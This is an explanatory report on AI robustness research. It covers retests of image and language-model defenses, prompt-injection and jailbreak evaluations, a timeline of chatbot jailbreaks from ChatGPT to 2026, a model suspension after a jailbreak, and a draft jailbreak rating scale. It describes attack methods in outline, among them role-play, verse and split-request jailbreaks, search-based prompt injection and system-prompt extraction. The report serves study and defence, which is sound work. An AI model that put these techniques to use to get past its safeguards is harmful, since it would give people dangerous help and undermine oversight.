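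Evaluation is harder partly because companies change their models without announcing it. A researcher who repeats an attack a few months later may be testing a different system under the same name. If the attack now fails, the model may have become more robust, or the company may have added a filter that catches only that attack.

The paper finds similar trouble in other areas:

- **Models that resist retraining.** Some researchers try to build models that stay safe even if an attacker retrains them. The attacker can then change the model's weights as well as its input, and there are often a thousand times as many weights as input values to search over.
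- **Poisoned training data.** A rigorous experiment requires training models from scratch both with and without the poisoned examples, which can cost millions of dollars per run for a large model.
- **Prompt injection.** Success is easier to measure, for example by checking whether the model sent an email it shouldn't have, but realistic test environments are expensive to build.

Rando and colleagues claim more in their title than their argument establishes. Their opening position is that progress has become "increasingly difficult to track", but a field can make progress that it can't measure well. They also discuss four opposing views.

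One view is that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from toy versions to real security. They could have invented a toy problem for language models too, such as jailbreaks of a fixed length, but mostly chose not to. The paper accepts demonstrations of ill-defined attacks if the potential harm is clear and immediate, and recommends narrow, formal problems to researchers seeking scientific understanding.

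Others think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image errors because some chatbot outputs are unacceptable in any context. A chatbot should never give instructions for building explosives, whereas an image classifier has to answer "guacamole" for some pictures but not for pictures of cats. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless.

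A third view is that several layers of imperfect safeguards may reduce failures enough. Rando and colleagues agree that such systems have protected users, but worry that the systems are too complex and secret for outsiders to test rigorously. Some researchers also point out that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues concede that this may be generally true, but consider it progress on average-case failures, with little improvement in the worst case.

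These last two disagreements depend on what counts as progress. A layered system that makes attacks slower and more expensive is a real improvement for a company that wants fewer people to obtain dangerous help, even if a determined expert can still get through. It is worth much less to a scientist who wants to know why models fail and whether a defense will hold against the next attack. The word "any" in the title is defensible only by the scientist's standard, and even then it seems too strong.

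### Misaligned research objectives

Schwinn and colleagues independently reached a similar diagnosis but put more of the blame on researchers' choice of problems. They argue that the field spent a decade improving benchmark numbers without testing defenses strictly enough, and now risks repeating the mistake by competing to break the newest commercial chatbots. They want university researchers to concentrate on open models and on questions with objective answers.

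For example, researchers could train a model to withhold a secret key unless its input contains a particular hidden phrase. An attack program then either extracts the key or doesn't, so nobody has to judge whether an answer is harmful. The researchers also know that a successful input exists, so if the program fails, it has missed an input that works.

Schwinn and colleagues also give two arguments against their own proposal. Simplified tests may miss the attacks that matter in practice. In 2024, for instance, people found that simple rewording got harmful requests past most leading models, a weakness that automated attacks hadn't revealed. Models also change so quickly that careful results on a small one may soon be out of date.

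Their other, more hopeful counterargument is that a chatbot filter can check both the request and the answer for harmful meaning. An image classifier outputs only a label, which gives a filter almost nothing to check, and early attempts to detect altered images mostly failed. The freedom of language makes jailbreaks hard to define, but it may also give defenders an advantage they didn't have with images.

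### Does the record show that the problem is intractable?

Most papers on adversarial robustness do not appear to be serious attempts to solve the same problem, so their limited results are weaker evidence that it is intractable than they would be if they were. RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 table lists 98 robust models, while Carlini's list has about 140 times as many papers. The leaderboard leaves out many defenses, but the difference still supports this reading. Waseda's additions for August 2026 include papers on traffic signs, thermal cameras, malware, satellite images and speech. Many of these attack or test a system without trying to repair it, and duplicated work further reduces the number of independent attempts.

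Artificial threat models are a less convincing excuse. Years of work on small pixel changes could have done little for real security even if it had succeeded, but researchers chose that problem because it was simpler than the real one. Rando and colleagues argue that if the field can't make progress on carefully defined problems, it has little hope with vaguer ones. This is probably the best argument for pessimism, although the CIFAR-10 record shows that the field did make progress on the simple problem.

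Bad incentives explain a good deal of the wasted effort. Researchers who propose a defense benefit from a high score, so they have less reason to look hard for an attack that would lower it. Retesting other people's defenses is also expensive with language models, and Schwinn and colleagues think many researchers lack the resources or the motive. But incentives don't explain why no complete solution has emerged, because anyone who found a defense that survived every attack would have become famous.

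Limited computing power matters more for research on language models than on images. On CIFAR-10, the scaling study by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that even vastly more computation wouldn't solve the robustness problem with current methods. This is less clear for language models. Schwinn and colleagues note that even the smallest models in common robustness tests have around seven billion parameters, which puts large experiments beyond many universities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists larger-scale adversarial training, new robustness algorithms and better red-teaming among the areas that need more work.

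So many people have failed to find a cheap, general fix that one probably doesn't exist, at least for models built and trained as they are now. It doesn't follow that the problem is intractable. The record could look much the same if the problem were difficult but solvable with money and sustained engineering, because few of these papers describe a well-funded team trying to protect one particular system against one kind of misuse.

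## Why did so many published defenses fail when retested?

Most of the defenses that failed had faced only weak attacks, or strong attacks designed for other targets. Four large retests between 2017 and 2025 covered 44 defenses, and the retesters got past 42 of them, at least in part. The other two used adversarial training. Carlini co-wrote all four retests, so they aren't independent, but RobustBench gives similar evidence. Its main CIFAR-10 table includes four methods from 2019 and 2020 that keep less than 2% accuracy under AutoAttack, two of which appeared at leading conferences.

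### Ten detectors that missed stronger attacks

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, retested the ten methods proposed in the first seven papers on detecting adversarial images. These methods only have to reject an altered image, without having to classify it correctly. Many had been tested only against simple attacks, such as the fast gradient sign method, which its inventors didn't design to be strong.

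One detector examined the classifier's inner layers and caught 99% of simple attacks. Carlini and Wagner tried a stronger attack that wasn't designed to evade the detector. The detection rate fell to 81%, and the detector wrongly rejected 28% of unaltered images. They then searched for images that would fool both the classifier and the detector, which defeated the detector completely. The alterations had to be 34% larger than those needed to fool the classifier alone, but people still couldn't see them.

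Another method looked for unusual statistical patterns in the pixels. It worked on handwritten digits only because the border pixels of those images are nearly always zero, and attacks tend to change them. The pattern disappeared on CIFAR-10.

The best of the ten defenses ran the network many times with random parts switched off and rejected images on which its answers varied. It still caught 60% of the images from the first attack that Carlini and Wagner designed for it. Their second attack looked for alterations that worked on many random versions of the network at once, and it succeeded 98% of the time. Testing only the first attack would have made the defense look much stronger than it was. The second attack needed alterations about five times larger than usual on CIFAR-10, so Carlini and Wagner considered this defense the only one of the ten that wasn't completely broken.

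### Obfuscated gradients

A defense can also make an attacker's search fail without removing the errors that the attacker is looking for. Suppose a program rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the image reaches the network. Values of 99, 100 and 101 all become 96. Because the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, it is zero here, and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. But under the usual limit of 8, the attacker can still raise a value of 100 to 108, which rounds to 112. This changes the network's input by 16, twice as much as the attacker changed the pixel.

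To find such alterations, the attacker rounds the image as usual but computes the gradient as if there were no rounding. Rounding changes each value only slightly, so that gradient usually points in roughly the right direction.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* names the problem and describes two other forms of it. Some defenses make random choices, so a gradient computed for one choice is a poor guide to the next, and the attacker has to average gradients over many choices. Others clean the image in a long series of steps that make the gradient shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large. The attacker can replace those steps with a simpler approximation when computing the gradient.

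The retest covered all nine papers at ICLR 2018 that claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a formal proof, so the retesters can't have picked easy targets. Seven of the nine methods relied on obfuscated gradients. Six of those failed completely and one failed partially. The table compares claimed accuracy under attack with the retest result for four of the seven, and for adversarial training.

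| Method | Images | Claimed | On retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Image cleaning, strongest version | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 33% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generator | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 47% |

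Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. Adding it to adversarial training made the network less robust than adversarial training alone, which reached about 50% accuracy under attack. The network had trained against an attack that the encoding weakened, so it never learned to resist a stronger one.

Obfuscated gradients often leave signs in a paper's own results. An attacker with full access to the model should do at least as well as one without it, a many-step attack should beat a one-step attack, and an attacker who can change the image without limit should always succeed. The thermometer paper reported 80% accuracy under its white-box attack but only 67% on images built to fool a different model, which should have been the weaker attack. In a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini showed an odder case from a leading security conference.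 The classifier's accuracy was 92% on clean images and rose to 100% on a subset of them under its developers' attack. He reversed the direction of the attack by changing one character of code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

k-Winners-Take-All, a defense that ICLR accepted in 2020, disrupts the gradient on purpose. Each layer of the network keeps its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are largest, so the output jumps about and the gradient gives little idea of what will happen a short distance away. The version on RobustBench has 79.28% clean accuracy and 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack. A better attack cut this to 7.40%. It mostly consisted of running AutoAttack's black-box component, which doesn't rely on gradients, 30 times from different starting points. The leaderboard therefore marks the AutoAttack figure as potentially unreliable.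 It also notes an adaptive attack that left another network with the same defense, this one adversarially trained, with 0.16%.

### Why better testing habits weren't enough

Almost no papers on defenses included an adaptive attack in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen defenses from three leading conferences, choosing each defense to illustrate a different idea, and reported every result. They got past all thirteen and reduced most to the accuracy of an undefended baseline model. The defenses' developers accepted the findings in every case but one, where nobody replied.

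Many of the original tests reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense, without adapting it to the new one. Others set the attack program to maximize a quantity that didn't track whether the attack succeeded, so even a perfect search could have failed. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. But no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defenses, so researchers couldn't rely on a standard attack program to test them.

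In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) was most worried that the defenses had failed in the same way as the 2018 ones, although their developers had argued at length that they weren't obfuscating gradients. He blamed a shortage of expert reviewers as well as the poor incentives for self-criticism. Each leading conference was receiving 50 to 100 papers on defenses, so some would be accepted without anyone qualified having checked them. Carlini also thought reviewers favored sweeping claims. Papers that claimed robustness only against a restricted attacker had trouble getting accepted, even when the claim was sound.

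### Language-model defenses and old prompts

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues ran a similar retest on twelve defenses for language models, chosen to cover a wide range of techniques. Some added instructions to the prompt or trained the model on known attacks. Others used a separate filter or a hidden check that injected instructions would disturb. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but in the retest the rate was above 90% for most of the defenses.

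The next table shows some of the prompt-injection results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model. The fixed attack is one standard text that comes with the benchmark, a set of simulated office and travel tasks. The search attack uses another language model to rewrite the text after each failure. It has up to 800 tries at each test case and succeeds if any one of them works. The last column gives the median number of tries in the successful cases.

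| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Median tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting (marks out trusted text) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON (hidden check) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

PIGuard and MELON look perfect against the fixed attack, but that attack also never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, an OpenAI model, with no added defense. The search attack succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of cases. PIGuard held up better than the other filters, but the model completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it.

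Testing a defense on a fixed set of prompts overstates its strength because the prompts are public and can't change when they fail. Developers can train on them or on similar prompts, and the model may learn to recognize the wording without learning to refuse the underlying request. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model on known kinds of jailbreak, failed on every harmful request in the retest. Adversarial training avoids this problem because its attacks change as the network changes.

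Old jailbreak prompts can even do worse than no jailbreak. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested three well-known prompts that tell the chatbot to play a character. With five tries per request, none worked on more than one of 100 harmful requests to GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4, two older models. Without a jailbreak, 7% of the requests worked on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude Sonnet 4. The best attack that disguised the request as another kind of task worked on 98% and 60%, though it had 36 tries. A test that used only the character prompts would have missed nearly all of this weakness.

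### Errors by automated judges

Automated judges add errors of their own. Luo and Han note that even recent judges produce both false positives and false negatives, and that no method clearly matches human judgments best.

False positives matter most when a defense is good. Suppose a model gives real help with 1% of harmful requests, and a judge correctly flags 90% of those answers but also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The measured attack success rate is 0.9% + 4.95%, or nearly 6%, and most of the counted successes are false positives. Repeated tries can make this worse. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, after 80 tries it will have flagged at least one answer to 55% of the requests, even if the model never helped.

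Luo and Han's results suggest that plain refusals rarely cause such errors. When they made each request 80 times without a jailbreak, their judge counted at least one success against Claude Sonnet 4 on 9% of requests. Even if all of these were mistakes, the judge would have been wrong about roughly one refusal in a thousand. But the odd answers that jailbreaks produce are harder to judge.

An attack program can also learn to exploit the scoring. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the program had to make a model print a chosen phrase. It learned to repeat a string many times, because models tend to echo repeated text. This earned a high score but showed nothing important about the defense. The researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases. False negatives, where a judge misses harmful answers, make a defense look stronger than it is.

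### Rules for testing a defense

The retests led to a set of recommendations that overlap a good deal:

- State what the attacker knows and may change, and make a claim specific enough for others to test, such as 90% accuracy at a given limit when the attacker has full access.
- Finish the defense before designing an attack on the whole of it. If the defense changes afterwards, attack it again.
- Run several strong attacks and count an input as a failure if any of them succeeds.
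- Report how many harmless inputs a detector or filter blocks. Carlini and Wagner suggest giving the detection rate at which 1% of harmless inputs are blocked.
- Test on more than one collection of data, and release the code.
- For language models, let skilled people attack the system as well as programs, and check the judge's verdicts by hand.

Researchers have become much better at sharing code. In 2017, seven of the ten detection methods had no public code, and Carlini and Wagner couldn't obtain it on request. By 2020, the code for all thirteen defenses was public or available on request. Testing with strong attacks has also become normal for adversarially trained image classifiers. Wu and colleagues used AutoAttack to support their 2025 record claim, and the 2026 work on catastrophic overfitting used it too. But AutoAttack doesn't adapt to the defense being tested, so passing it is weaker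 evidence that an unusual design like k-Winners-Take-All is robust.

Papers on language models have followed the rules less closely. Nasr and colleagues thought that testing in 2025 was worse than for image classifiers a decade earlier, because most researchers used fixed prompts or ran general-purpose attacks without adapting them. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found that papers rarely report a margin of error, although some use as few as 40 or 50 prompts. If an attack works on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%. Beyer and colleagues also ran the same attack on the same small model with several reasonable settings, such as different conversation formats, and the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. A paper could report a difference of that size as an improvement even if the defense had no effect.

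Luo and Han's September 2026 study follows more of the rules. They gave the attacks within each category the same number of tries, counted successes the same way throughout, measured how useful the defended models remained, and released their code. But they relied on a single automated judge and on attacks from earlier papers, so their finding that well-chosen combinations of defenses provide substantial safety applies mainly to known attacks. *Adversarial Example Defenses (2017)* tested combinations of weak image defenses against attacks designed for them and found the combinations little stronger than their parts. Nasr and colleagues also got past combined filters.

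### What survived, and how realistic the retests are

Adversarial training has held up well. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' method fell only from 45.8% in 2017 to 44.04% on RobustBench in April 2026, despite better attacks. The other defense that survived the 2018 retest was a variant of adversarial training with a much weaker claim of about 15% accuracy at half the usual limit. The retest did not include certified defenses.

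Nasr and colleagues also left out some designs that would have resisted their attacks, so the twelve failures don't show that every published defense against prompt injection fails. In these designs, the model decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted material, so hidden instructions can't add new ones. This works only for tasks that can be planned in advance, and it makes the system less useful.

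Attackers in the retests may also know more than real ones do. *Beware the Black-Box (2020)* treats as an open question whether defenses that fail against a fully informed attacker might still stop a less informed one. Secrecy has sometimes helped very little. Carlini and Wagner attacked one detector by building their own copy from different training images, and the attacks they made with the copy fooled the original 98% of the time. Secrecy helped somewhat more with MELON. On one open model, the search attack succeeded in 76% of cases without knowledge of the defense and in 95% with full knowledge. When testing filters, Nasr and colleagues also let the attack program see the filter's confidence score after every try, which a public chatbot would normally keep hidden.

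The number of tries may matter more than secrecy. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 comparable test cases, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them. But most individual attempts failed. In one test case, 11.1% of attempts succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode without a defense, and 0.4% succeeded with the MELON defense. At those rates an attacker would need about 9 tries on average without MELON and 250 with it. The evidence is weak because the participants varied in skill, and against one version of GPT-5 the success rate rose slightly with MELON, from 1.9% to 2.4%. If the reduction for Gemini is real, it could matter to a company that suspends accounts after repeated attacks, even though a retest that allows 800 tries would probably count the defense as broken.

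## How soon after release have chatbots been jailbroken?

In the best-documented releases since 2022, someone made the new chatbot break one of its developer's rules within days or even hours. Universal jailbreaks are much harder to find. In July 2026, a systematic search found hundreds of them in two leading models and none in two others. Because "jailbroken within days" can mean either that a chatbot broke one rule or that someone found a universal jailbreak, it is a poor guide to how secure a model is.

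### The record since ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Two days later, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*, a collection of examples of users getting past its refusals, often by asking for fiction or role play. In one example, ChatGPT gave instructions for making a petrol bomb.

Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to testers on 7 February 2023. The next day Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got it to reveal its hidden instructions, and Microsoft confirmed to The Verge that they were genuine. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, and Alex Albert, a student who collected jailbreaks, announced one for it two days later. Wired reported that Alex Polyakov, who ran the security company Adversa AI, needed only a couple of hours to make GPT-4 produce homophobic statements and phishing emails. That figure is the time he spent working, not the time since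 release.

Many later reports came from companies that sell AI security. Cisco, working with researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. NeuralTrust reported jailbreaks of xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5. AIM Intelligence, a South Korean company, claimed to have jailbroken Claude Opus 4.6 in 30 minutes.

Two independent organizations have tested the newest models. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, compared four leading models under identical conditions in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models, gives the chance that a single attack gets help with chemical or biological weapons.

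The table gives an early public report for each system, though not always the first. The last two rows give the date of the test report, so they don't show how soon after release the systems were jailbroken.

| System and release date | Early report | Who found it | What it unlocked | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 30 Nov 2022 | Same day | Users | Single harmful answers | Informal, by other users |
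| Bing chatbot, 7 Feb 2023 | 1 day | A student | Hidden instructions | Microsoft confirmed it |
| GPT-4, 14 Mar 2023 | 2 days | A student | Answers the model normally refuses | Informal, by other users |
| DeepSeek-R1, 20 Jan 2025 | 11 days | Security vendor and university | Answers to all 50 harmful test requests | US government test of a later version |
| Grok 4, 9 July 2025 | 2 days | Security vendor | Petrol bomb instructions, among others | None known |
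| GPT-5, 7 Aug 2025 | 1 day | Security vendor | Petrol bomb instructions | None known |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 Feb 2026 | "30 minutes" | Security vendor | Harmful answers, by its own account | None known |
| Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 3 days or less | Amazon researchers | Known software flaws and one demonstration of an exploit | Anthropic, with Amazon and the US government |
| Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Report of 29 July 2026 | FAR.AI | 448 and 249 universal jailbreaks | None known |
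| GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon | Reports of 17 and 18 Nov 2026 | Gray Swan | Chemical weapons help in 1.4% and 5.7% of single attempts | None known |

The intervals show no clear trend over four years, and they are a poor guide to robustness. DeepSeek-R1 has the longest interval, at 11 days, but it failed to block any of the requests in Cisco's test. The 11 days mostly reflect how long Cisco took to run and publish the test, and the attack could well have worked on the first day.

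How soon a chatbot is jailbroken also depends on how many people try. At the 1.4% success rate that Gray Swan gives for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons, 100 independent attempts have a 76% chance of producing at least one success, and a famous chatbot attracts far more attempts than that on its first day. If each new model were ten times harder to break than the last but ten times as many people tried, the first success would take about as long as before. Attempts aren't independent, though, because an attacker can learn from failures. Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

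How reliable a report is depends a good deal on who made it. A security vendor that breaks a famous model gets press coverage and may sell the remedy, so a claim like AIM Intelligence's is best treated as advertising until someone else confirms it. Cisco also sells AI security, but its test is stronger evidence because Cisco used a standard set of requests and worked with university co-authors. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, later tested a newer version of DeepSeek-R1. With a common jailbreak, it complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

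Developers have the opposite incentive, to make any jailbreak of their model look minor. Government institutes have less to gain either way, but they often test models before release. If the developer fixes a weakness they find at that stage, it doesn't appear in a table like this one.

### What counts as "jailbroken"

The mildest events on record are answers that embarrass the developer, such as GPT-4's homophobic statements. Bing's leaked hidden instructions were also harmless in themselves. Anthropic excludes this kind of leak from the jailbreaks it tries to prevent, and it publishes Claude's hidden instructions.

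If a jailbroken chatbot gives instructions for a petrol bomb, its answer is harmful, but anyone can find the same instructions with a search engine. The answer shows that a safeguard failed, but not that the failure helped an attacker. It is also weak evidence that the chatbot would answer more dangerous requests, which the developer may block with separate classifiers.

FAR.AI counts an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons or cybersecurity. It combined over 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each model it tested, 1,000 at random and 500 with expert guidance. None passed the threshold on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model. The result applies only to those known techniques, and a skilled person working on one model for weeks might do better.

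The danger of even a universal jailbreak is limited by the model's capabilities, so an attacker gains little if the model can provide no more information than a textbook. The most serious jailbreaks give people help they couldn't get elsewhere, and almost none of the early reports included a test for that.

Jailbreaks written as poems show how much the threshold matters. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) measured how often harmful requests succeed when written as verse. In the paper's first version, which covered 25 models (a later one covers 31), hand-written poems succeeded 62% of the time on average, ranging from 0% on one small OpenAI model to 100% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a program turned 1,200 standard requests into verse, the average success rate rose from 8% to 43%. That rate is far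 too high for a safe product, but it would fall short of FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak.

Jailbreak prompts written in verse also help explain why the time between release and jailbreak is so short. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model, so anyone can try an old technique on a new one as soon as it is released.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a jailbreak led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5, a commercial chatbot, three days after its release. Anthropic had released it on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic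 added classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. As a "safety margin", it deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless too.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private groups and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours red-teaming the model before launch, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to the company who said the government had also approved the release.

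Researchers at Amazon, however, found a way past the safeguards and described it in a report that reached the government. Anthropic doesn't say when they found it. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before providing either model to any foreign destination or foreign national, including those inside the United States. The letter, which News Times (2026) quotes, gave no end date. Harvard Law Review identifies it as an "is informed" requirement, which the government imposes by notifying a company directly. It also notes that the law hadn't settled whether a chatbot's reply to a foreigner counts as an export.

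Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

#### What Amazon found

Anthropic at first described the technique as narrow. It said in a statement on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the method essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The demonstration Anthropic had seen turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

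Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June after more than two weeks of work with Amazon and the government, reports that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed only routine defensive work and none of Mythos 5's special abilities.

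That conclusion is plausible, but it comes from Anthropic, which has a strong interest in calling the problem minor. Anthropic's own list of activities that the classifiers should block includes developing exploits, which it categorizes as "high-risk dual use", meaning that the work has legitimate uses but could do serious harm. The demonstration therefore seems to have gone beyond the safety margin, even if it gave attackers nothing new.

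The government's public statements don't settle the matter. Anthropic complained that the 12 June letter gave no details of the security concern. CyberScoop reports that Amazon's findings had alarmed the administration. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks" (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). According to Dawn, the worry was that the models could reach foreign military intelligence. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a congressional committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to.

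#### What changed before the models returned

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations without a license. His letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), cited "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols and standards. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) counts 18 days from the first letter to the last. Fable 5 was available again on 1 July.

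The main technical change was a new classifier aimed at the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few remaining answers may lack the detail an attacker would need. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The fix also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, although by Anthropic's account the gap it closed gave attackers no new ability.

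CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic says that its researchers agree both versions are "extraordinarily strong".

Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It opened a program for outside researchers to submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. According to Fortune (2026), it also plans to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to develop a common severity score for jailbreaks and a shared playbook for responding to them.

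Anthropic and the government had no such scale in June, and they disagreed about what a narrow jailbreak justified. Anthropic argued that if every narrow jailbreak led to a recall, no leading developer could release new models, because every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses. The government could reasonably answer that a company shouldn't be the only judge of whether a weakness in its own safeguards is minor.

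### How the Jailbreak Rating Framework works

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has since published a draft scale for such cases, called the Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari described it in *Explained* in November 2026. It covers only jailbreaks that get past a model's cybersecurity safeguards, so it doesn't apply to the petrol-bomb jailbreaks in the table or to jailbreaks that produce help with chemical weapons. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Forum advises against relying on the draft before then.

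An assessor scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four criteria. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure how likely someone is to use the jailbreak. The scores combine into a final rating from low to critical, but the capability gain score limits how much the other three can change it.

The next table uses the scale to grade Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 and a universal cybersecurity jailbreak of Grok 4.5 of the kind FAR.AI looked for. The grades are rough, unofficial estimates based on the public descriptions.

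| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 | Fable 5 | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | As capable as the model without safeguards | 0 | Uncertain |
| Capability scope | One action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack | 1 | 2 or 3 |
| Ease of deployment | An expert must steer it | A novice can automate an attack with little effort | 1 or 2 | 2 |
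| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense or special access | Anyone can look it up | 1 or 2 | 2 |

If Anthropic's tests are right, the Fable 5 jailbreak gets a 0 for capability gain, because much weaker models could do the same work, and the other three scores hardly matter. The developer should still deal with a jailbreak that gets a zero, but ordinary security practices should be enough. If Amazon's method had worked on vulnerabilities that no other model could find, the same simple prompt could have received a high rating.

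The jailbreak of Grok 4.5 scores high for scope because FAR.AI's threshold requires it to work on most requests, and high for discovery because finding one cost only about $58 using public techniques. But its score for capability gain depends on how Grok 4.5 compares with the models already freely available to attackers. If some of those models are just as good at cyberattacks, that score is 0, even for a cheap universal jailbreak.

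Anthropic's earlier draft of a similar scale makes the same point with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. Every security scanner now detects it, so a jailbreak that led a model to do the same thing today would have a severity of zero.

This moving baseline makes sense for a company deciding which vulnerability to fix first, but it is less suitable for tracking robustness over time. If one developer releases a powerful model with no safeguards, jailbreaks of every similar model are rated less severe, even though nobody's safeguards have improved and attackers have more help than before.

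A score based only on the jailbreak can also leave out where the model is running. According to Kumari, Microsoft thinks companies should judge an incident by its consequences, such as whether someone gained unauthorized access to data. The same jailbreak could be trivial in a simple chatbot and serious in an agent that can read a company's files and run programs.

### What the record leaves out

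People rarely report failed attempts to jailbreak a chatbot, so the record of early jailbreaks consists almost entirely of successes. It can't show what share of attempts worked or how many testers gave up. FAR.AI's study is unusual because it reports the number of attacks on each model, including the two models on which every search for a universal jailbreak failed.

The earliest reports are also mostly about the least dangerous failures, because people who want to be first pick requests where the safeguards are probably weak. Instructions for a petrol bomb are a convenient choice because the result is dramatic and a journalist can understand it. Testing whether a model gives real help with a biological weapon takes experts and much more time, and a responsible researcher wouldn't publish the answer.

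Some successful jailbreaks have probably gone unreported. Criminals who find a useful one have reason to keep it secret. Even well-meaning researchers may stay quiet, because *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that they lack a safe and reliable way to tell companies what they have found. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he has direct experience of the problem.

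Old jailbreak claims are hard to check because developers keep changing their models and filters. During the Fable 5 suspension, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency set up a permanent process for assessing new jailbreaks. Government staff would reproduce each reported attack, try variants of it, test it on other companies' models and rate the risk. They could then independently check a claim like AIM Intelligence's "30 minutes" while the model version in question was still running.

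## Have deployed safeguards become harder to break?

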